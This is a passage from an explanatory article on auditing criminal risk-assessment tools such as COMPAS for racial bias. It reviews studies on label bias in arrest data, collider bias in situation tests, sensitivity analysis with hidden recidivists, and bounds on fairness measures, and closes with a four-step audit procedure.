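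The surveys largely determine the direction of the change. They show that the police are more likely to arrest Black men than white men for the same drug or driving offence, so the simulation adds more missing offences per arrest to white men's records. Matching on the totals then pairs white people with Black people who have more arrests than they do, and the tools respond to the arrests. The study is therefore better evidence of the gap's size than of its existence, and its estimate of the size depends on how well the surveys measure arrest rates.

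For Hispanic people, the gap barely changed, and for two tools it shrank. The last two Hispanic column headings in the published table appear to be swapped, so the figures above use the only order that fits its other results. Zilka and colleagues put little weight on these results. The victim survey has too few Hispanic cases, so they applied white people's arrest rates to Hispanic people for everything except drugs and driving. Hispanic ethnicity in the database is also guessed from surnames, in a county where about 40% of residents are Hispanic.

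They varied their main assumptions to test whether the results held. The published run assigned all the estimated offences to people already in the file. The alternatives assigned 30%, 50% or 80% of them, or a share estimated from data. These alternatives made the gap for Black people slightly smaller. They also changed how strongly past arrests attract missing offences, how many years of arrests count, and how wide the matching bands are. The gap depended more on the tool than on any of these choices. The results for Hispanic people changed a good deal.

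In another test, they multiplied Black people's arrest rates by two, three and five. Multiplying by five doubled the NCA gap to 14.2 points. They did not test lower rates because, they argued, a smaller disparity would not increase the harm. This leaves out the case that Fogliato and colleagues found for violence.

Other weaknesses are harder to test. The arrest rates are national, but the records come from one county, where policing may differ. The surveys miss people in prison and many without a home, and they rely on honest answers. No data show how undetected offences are spread among individuals, so the allocation is an assumption. The file also excludes people who have never been arrested. OGRS3 was designed for another country, so its result in Texas is weak evidence about its use in England.

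Matching on past offending also does not guarantee equal future risk, because neighbourhood may still affect offending, as it does in the linear model. Some of the gap that Zilka and colleagues found could therefore reflect a real difference in risk. The study is good evidence that matching on arrests can hide a gap several times larger than the one it reveals, but weaker evidence that all of the larger gap is unfair.

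### The salary and the suburb

Auditors can also test a tool directly by changing a person's race in the input and seeing whether the output changes. This adapts situation testing, in which researchers send out pairs of job applicants who are alike except for race, sex or age. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias*, call the software version the naive situation test and show how it can fail.

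In one example, a company predicts salaries from race, education and suburb. Three white and three Black people are all highly educated. The model predicts more than $50,000 for everyone in suburb A and $50,000 or less for everyone in suburb B. Changing a person's race never changes the prediction, so the model passes an audit that checks only for that. But two of the three white people live in suburb A, compared with one of the three Black people, so the model predicts the higher salary for twice as many white people as equally educated Black people.

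Xu and colleagues assume that race and salary both affect where a person lives, which makes suburb a collider. Race also affects salary directly. Comparing only people in the same suburb creates a second association between race and salary, which cancels the real effect of race and hides the discrimination.

The unbiased situation test holds fixed only the causes of the outcome, such as education, and not its effects, such as suburb. An auditor who has the model but not the training data cannot drop suburb, because the model requires a value for it. The test therefore runs the model with each suburb in turn and averages the predictions, weighting each suburb by its share of the population.

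This weighting fails in the paper's own example. Half of the six people live in suburb A, so the average chance of a high salary is 50% for both races, and the test detects no discrimination. To recover the two thirds and one third, the auditor must weight suburbs by where people of each race and education level live. Census tables could supply those figures, which are more detailed than the published formula requires.

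The unbiased test did better than the naive one in experiments. Xu and colleagues used census data on 46,447 adults and added a simulated suburb, which raised the models' accuracy from about 81% to 90%. They then audited 1% of the records. For a decision tree, the naive test found 56% of the unfair cases, and 80% of the cases it flagged were unfair. The unbiased test found 72%, and 99% of its flags were correct. For a neural network, the tests found similar shares of the unfair cases (68% and 69%), but the unbiased test raised fewer false alarms. These models could use race directly, which may be why the weighting did less harm there than in the salary example.

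The auditor needs to know every direct cause of the outcome, which of the model's inputs are effects of the outcome, and how those effects are distributed. A regulator might manage this for salaries by listing the legitimate grounds for higher pay, but it is harder for reoffending. The rule against including effects of the outcome does not exclude the arrest record, because the record comes before any reoffending.

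Xu and colleagues cover a case closer to this one, in which an input looks like a cause only because the true cause is hidden. Here the hidden cause is past offending, which makes the arrest record look like a cause of reoffending. Holding the record fixed then opens a path between race and reoffending, so the auditor must also hold fixed a variable that blocks the path. In the arrest graph that variable is neighbourhood, which may be missing from the data behind a neighbourhood-blind tool. The next section covers what an auditor can do without it.

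Colliders can also make a fair process look unfair. Binkyte and colleagues imagine an audit of hiring that relies on labour union records. People with liberal views are more likely to join a union, and so are people who get the job. The conservatives in the records are therefore mostly people the employer hired, while the liberals include many it didn't. The employer seems to favour conservatives even if it treats everyone alike.

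### The case for auditing against the record

Anyone with the scores and records of later convictions can check calibration, and others can repeat the check. These audits find real faults. For example, Craik and colleagues found that two predictors of sexual reoffending that were in use underestimated proven reoffending by a wide margin, and the ministry commissioned further work on them.

Hamilton and Ugwudike describe *Ewert v Canada* (2018), in which the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the prison system for using risk tools that nobody had tested on Indigenous people. An audit against simulated offending could not easily meet a comparable standard of proof, because its result depends on assumptions that the other side can dispute. The unstable results for Hispanic people in Harris County show how much these assumptions can matter.

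Matching on prior convictions also reflects what the law lets courts consider. Zilka and colleagues note that previous convictions may raise the minimum sentence under sentencing guidelines. Offences that the police never discovered have no such effect. In the count example, a tool that predicted offending accurately would give the person from the lightly patrolled neighbourhood the higher score because of crimes that nobody has reported, charged or proved. Many people would think it unjust to detain someone on that basis, even if the estimate were right on average.

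This is a good argument for giving equal weight to equal records when a court sentences someone for proven conduct. It is less persuasive for pretrial detention, which rests on a claim about future behaviour. An audit that matches people on their records cannot test that claim.

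## Auditing a risk tool when offending is not observed

To test a claim about future offending, an auditor has to relate rearrest to offending, but court data record rearrest and not offending. Arrest data alone cannot establish how the two are related. In the linear model, an auditor who knows everyone's neighbourhood, past arrests and later arrests can calculate two correlations. The correlation between neighbourhood and arrests is α + βγ in both periods, and the correlation between past and later arrests is (α + βγ)² + γ²δ. These depend on four unknown parameters, so very different parameter values can fit the same data.

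If the correlations are 0.4 and 0.224, as in the earlier example with β = 0, every row of this table fits them exactly. The last two columns give neighbourhood's covariance with later arrests and with later offending among people with the same record.

| Neighbourhood's effect on arrests (α) | Neighbourhood's effect on offending (β) | Effect of offending on arrests (γ) | Persistence (δ) | Link with rearrest | Link with future offending |
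|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | +0.310 | −0.064 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.40 | +0.310 | +0.146 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.18 | +0.310 | +0.517 |

An auditor who checks a neighbourhood-blind tool against rearrest will find it lenient on people from heavily policed places, to the same degree in all three rows. Measured against offending, the tool is too harsh on them in the first row and too lenient in the other two.

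*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes, as a proof of concept, a "Data Bias Profile", a set of measures for detecting label bias and other faults in a dataset without outside information. For arrests, no such measure can be enough by itself, because the data are identical in the first and last rows even though label bias is severe in the first and absent in the last. The auditor needs either an assumption or a new measurement.

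### Assuming a number of hidden reoffenders

A sensitivity analysis varies an assumption that nobody can check and records when the conclusion changes. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* applies one to rearrest. The auditor assumes that a share h of white defendants are "hidden recidivists", people who reoffend without being caught. The auditor then moves that many people from "did not reoffend" to "reoffended" and recalculates each fairness measure for the most extreme choices of whom to move. This requires only scores, race and rearrests, so it works even if the data contain no addresses.

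The analysis assumes that the police never arrest anyone who has not reoffended. To keep the presentation simple, it also assumes that they catch every Black defendant who reoffends, so h measures how much more reoffending goes undetected among white defendants. The true false positive rate for white defendants then has these limits:

```
lowest   =  (F − h) ÷ (N − h)
highest  =   F      ÷ (N − h)
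```

Among white defendants, F is the share whom the tool labelled high-risk and the police did not rearrest, and N is the share whom the police did not rearrest.

In the COMPAS data, the police rearrested about 39% of white defendants, 12 percentage points fewer than Black defendants. Setting h to 0.12 therefore makes the two groups' reoffending rates equal. The white false positive rate could then be anywhere from about 5% to 29%, and the false negative rate from about 37% to 60%. The corresponding rates for Black defendants, 44.9% and 28.0%, fall outside these ranges. The error rates therefore differ even when the two groups reoffend at equal rates, although some defenders of COMPAS attributed the difference to unequal rates of reoffending.

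The size of the inequality depends on how the tool scored the hidden recidivists. The gap in false positives is smaller for reoffending than for rearrest only if the tool labelled fewer than 23.5% of them high-risk, and the gap in false negatives is smaller only if it labelled more than about 52% high-risk. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one gap must be at least as large for reoffending as for rearrest. If the share is between those two figures, both gaps are larger for reoffending.

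Calibration is more fragile. Auditors often test it by regressing rearrest on the score and race, and they call the tool calibrated if race adds nothing statistically significant. COMPAS passes this test for rearrest. With h at 0.04, which corresponds to white reoffenders being about 9% less likely than Black reoffenders to be rearrested, it could fail for reoffending, depending on who the hidden recidivists are. With h at 0.07, which corresponds to their being about 15% less likely, it fails regardless of who the hidden recidivists are.

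Cofone and Khern-am-nuai state flatly that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest and biased as a measure of reoffending. The sensitivity analysis supports the second claim only if there is a difference of roughly that size.

The researchers' second example starts from the opposite finding, that a tool overestimated white people's risk when judged by rearrest. They built the tool from Pennsylvania data on everyone sentenced in the state's criminal courts between 2004 and 2006, and tested it on 55,031 people. With h at 0.03, it could be calibrated for reoffending, and above 0.13 it could underestimate white people's risk. In a version of the test that compares people at each score level, 1,001 hidden recidivists among 31,607 white people, or 6.9% of the white people who would then have reoffended, were enough to remove the apparent overestimate. A developer who lowered white people's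 scores to match their rearrests might therefore be correcting an error that does not exist.

The same test shows a weakness of relying on statistical significance. COMPAS fails it with 20 hidden recidivists if all of them have a score of 8 out of 10, and with 30 if their scores are spread more evenly. A result that depends on 20 people may reveal little about how large the unfairness is. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses this by having the auditor set the largest acceptable disparity in advance. It also separates certifying a violation, with a controlled risk of false alarm, from screening for possible violations, and applies both to COMPAS. Because a tolerance alone does not address label bias, an auditor could combine it with assumed values of h.

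COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants, but when h is 0.12 the limits run from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84. The extremes are unlikely, because hidden recidivists probably have a wide range of scores.

The assumption that the police catch every reoffender in one group is the larger problem. In the count example, 80% of residents in each area offended within two years, but the police rearrested only 29% of residents in one area and 55% in the other. Hidden recidivists therefore made up 51% and 25% of residents, far more than the 7% that overturns the COMPAS finding. The limits on error rates still hold for each group, but when both groups contain hidden recidivists, which group has the higher error rate depends on assumptions about both.

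The data do not give a reliable estimate of the share of reoffenders who escape rearrest either. When the researchers applied two published estimators to the COMPAS data, one gave 12% to 18% for white reoffenders and the other gave about 55%. Both estimators rely on assumptions about how predictable reoffending is, which the researchers consider unlikely to hold.

### Measuring offending in another way

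An auditor can narrow the range of assumptions by measuring offending directly in a small sample. They would draw people at random from each group at each score level, follow them for the same period as the rearrest data, and record their offending through confidential interviews or drug tests. Comparing the groups at equal scores then tests calibration on a measure closer to true offending than rearrest is.

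If 39% of one group and 46% of the other reoffend, the sample needs about 800 people from each group for a conventional significance test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a gap of four points, it needs about 2,400 from each. Existing surveys are a poor substitute because most follow young people in particular places.

Victims' reports cover crimes whose offenders the police never identified. In *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) combined these reports with police data. They first used 11,145 incidents from a national survey of victims to estimate how the chance that the police learn of a violent crime depends on its features, such as injury, weapon, and the victim's relationship to the offender. They then weighted each crime in the police records by the inverse of that chance, so a recorded crime of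 a kind that the police learn of half the time counts as two crimes. The table shows their estimates.

| Offence | Known to police, Black offenders | Known to police, white offenders | Leads to arrest, Black offenders | Leads to arrest, white offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence | 21% | 19% | 5% | 5% |
| Robbery | 55% | 51% | 9% | 17% |
| Aggravated assault | 63% | 60% | 25% | 34% |
| Simple assault | 47% | 45% | 18% | 22% |

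About half of violent offences became known to the police, and one in five led to an arrest. The arrest rate was 21% for white offenders and 17% for Black offenders, with standard errors of 7 and 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. After accounting for the features of each crime, the analysis found a clear racial difference only for robbery.

Given these results, undetected violent offending may be more common among Black defendants, so an auditor should try values of h in both directions. The rates also apply to offences, whereas h applies to people. If each offence has a 20% chance of leading to arrest, 80% of people who reoffend once escape rearrest, but only 33% of those who reoffend five times do. The auditor therefore also needs to assume how often people reoffend, which police records without personal identifiers cannot show.

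Victim reports leave out drug and traffic offences, where policing intensity matters most. The study also omits homicide and most property crime, because victims of property crime rarely see the offender. Its estimates for sex offences are very uncertain, with standard errors of 17 to 20 percentage points. The method assumes that, among crimes with the same recorded features, victims' reporting rates are the same in the survey and in the places covered by the police records. The public survey data contain little about location, so they cannot show how arrest rates vary between neighbourhoods.

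Crime reporting varies between neighbourhoods. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews research linking people's willingness to report crime with neighbourhood poverty and with whether they see the police as just. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) notes that the police do not record every report. In Kensington, for example, they tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents. Racially mixed communities there were less willing to report crime.

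Auditing the tool only on rearrest for violence is the easiest option and depends less on patrols, but it replaces one local bias with another. In their study of 16 states, Fogliato and colleagues warn that a tool trained on Tennessee data should underestimate reoffending in Memphis, where few assaults lead to arrest. They also expect such tools to underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because few of their offences lead to arrest. Trying to correct the tool using rearrest data alone could make both errors worse.

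### Modelling the gap

An auditor can also use a statistical model that treats offending as an unobserved variable, as Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) do in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*. Their equations for arrests have the same form as those of the linear model. The analyst gives each parameter a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst knows about it before seeing the data. The model then estimates each person's offending and the uncertainty in that estimate.

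They tested this on simulated data from the arrest model of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. It predicted offending better than tools trained on rearrest at every value of β, whether or not those tools used neighbourhood as an input, and almost as well as a model trained on offending itself. Its errors were also unrelated to neighbourhood, whereas both rearrest tools made systematic errors.

However, the analyst had to supply the decisive information. Vague priors were enough for α and persistence, but β and γ needed narrow priors, which the researchers centred on the true values. The narrow priors were needed because arrest data cannot distinguish between the rows of the table at the start of this section. When the researchers gave the model a wrong β, the neighbourhood-related errors returned. They conclude that predictions of crime from arrests always depend on prior assumptions about crime.

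The method is more convincing where outside evidence exists. Mikhaeil and colleagues also predicted diabetes from survey data on diagnoses. An earlier study found that 29% of Americans with diabetes but no health insurance were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Mikhaeil and colleagues used these figures to set how severe the disease must be in each group before a doctor diagnoses it. Blood tests provided the true outcome, and the model matched it better than ordinary regressions on diagnoses did. For offending, the nearest equivalent would be separate estimates of the chance of arrest for each neighbourhood and type of offence.

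Software makes such models easier to fit. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) describes packages for the statistical language R that handle misclassified yes-or-no outcomes and intermediate variables. But convenient assumptions can remove the effect an auditor is looking for. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) models Baltimore with the same chance of a crime being reported in every neighbourhood, and acknowledges that differences between neighbourhoods in that chance would affect its results.

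### Reporting a range

An auditor can report the range of figures consistent with what is known about how people entered the data, rather than one corrected figure. Zhu, Sabri and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling*, add a variable to the causal graph for whether a person is in the file, with arrows into it from whatever affects inclusion. They then calculate the lowest and highest values a fairness measure could take in the full population.

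Suppose that whether someone is in the file depends only on their postcode, and that a tool flags 20% of one group in postcode A and 50% in postcode B. However the group is actually split between the two postcodes, the tool would flag between 20% and 50% of it overall. If census data show that 70% of the group live in A, the figure is exactly 29%. Such outside data can partly make up for a file without reliable addresses. The bounds for stop data work in a similar way.

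Zhu and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example of nine people, six of whom are in a police file. A risk tool classifies all six correctly and so looks fair, but it misclassifies the other three. Among all nine, it identifies all three high-risk Black people but only one of the two high-risk white people. In tests on real and synthetic data, existing methods trained on selected data produced unfair tools, while their method produced tools that were fair in the full population, even with limited outside data.

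The guarantee holds only if the causal graph is correct. Police files include people partly because they offended, so people in the file differ from neighbours in the same postcode who are not in it. The method also corrects for how people were selected but not for errors in the labels, so if the label is rearrest, the range describes fairness in predicting rearrest rather than reoffending.

Zhu and colleagues measure fairness by comparing groups after holding fixed "admissible" features, such as past convictions, which they consider legitimate grounds for a decision. But past convictions depend on policing, so this measure misses the same bias that matching people on their arrest records does.

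The outcome data also exclude people a judge detains, since they cannot be rearrested on the street. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with outcomes observed for only some people. It splits the observed disparity between groups into components and gives sufficient conditions for keeping the true disparity below a chosen limit.

### What a proxy can prove

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) examines when an audit on a proxy supports a conclusion about the true outcome. Its fairness standard, sufficiency, is essentially what a calibration audit tests. The auditor draws a graph of how the proxy arises. Rearrest is a consequence of reoffending, so it counts as unbiased if group membership affects it only through reoffending, and as biased otherwise.

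| | Audit on the proxy finds a gap | Audit on the proxy finds no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased proxy | The true outcome has a gap too | The true outcome has no gap, given further assumptions |
| Biased proxy | No conclusion | The true outcome has a gap, given further assumptions |

The further assumptions mostly rule out coincidences and proxies too noisy to reveal a gap. In one simple case that meets them, the police arrest only people who reoffend, and every reoffender has the same chance of rearrest. The rearrest rate at each score is then a fixed fraction of the reoffending rate, so a tool is calibrated across groups for rearrest if and only if it is calibrated across groups for reoffending.

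Where policing differs between neighbourhoods, rearrest is a biased proxy for offending, so passing a calibration test on rearrest is evidence against calibration on offending. This bias depends on policing during the follow-up period, not on how the arrest record arose. If a city equalised its patrols after people acquired their records, rearrest would become an unbiased proxy, and an ordinary audit could reveal the bias in the records.

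Mhasawade and colleagues confirmed these patterns in simulations, then reanalysed the synthetic health data that Obermeyer's team released. A tool that predicted medical costs without using race was miscalibrated for both costs and chronic illness. Adding race made it roughly calibrated for costs, so it would have seemed fairer to a developer who checked only costs, but the change widened the racial gap in chronic illness among patients with the same score.

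They could detect this because they treated the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased proxy. Their approach needs at least one unbiased proxy, and they don't say how to identify a biased proxy without one. No measure of offending is clearly unbiased. Drug tests may come closest, but they only measure drug use. Interviews qualify only if people in different neighbourhoods are equally honest.

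### A procedure for the audit

An auditor can combine these methods in four steps:

1. **Draw the graph.** Include offending, policing intensity, the arrest record, the score and rearrest, and mark which ones the data contain. Draw separate arrows from neighbourhood to offending and to arrest, and add race if the audit compares racial groups.
2. **List everything the data condition on.** This includes the arrest that put people in the file, the release that made rearrest possible, any variables used for matching, and the score itself.
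3. **Report results for rearrest and for assumed offending side by side.** Use several assumptions, with limits taken from surveys or victim reports where they exist. Include assumptions that favour each group.
4. **State the assumption at which the conclusion flips.** Express it in terms that someone who knows the local police could dispute, such as a difference in the chance of arrest.

In the linear example at the start of this section, the tool is too lenient on people from heavily policed places when judged by rearrest. If offending has the effect on arrests given in the first two rows (γ = 0.4), the conclusion for offending reverses when β is about 0.076. This is slightly below the earlier threshold of 0.086 because α must now fall as β rises to keep fitting the same data. Across all values of γ and δ that the data allow, the reversal occurs at a β between about 0.03 and 0.12. If the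 linear model is right, an auditor who can show that the effect of neighbourhood is above this range can conclude that the tool is too lenient whether judged by rearrest or by offending.

An auditor of COMPAS could report that the tool is calibrated by race for rearrest. It is also calibrated by race for reoffending if the police catch the same share of Black and white reoffenders, but not if they catch every Black reoffender and miss 15% of white ones.
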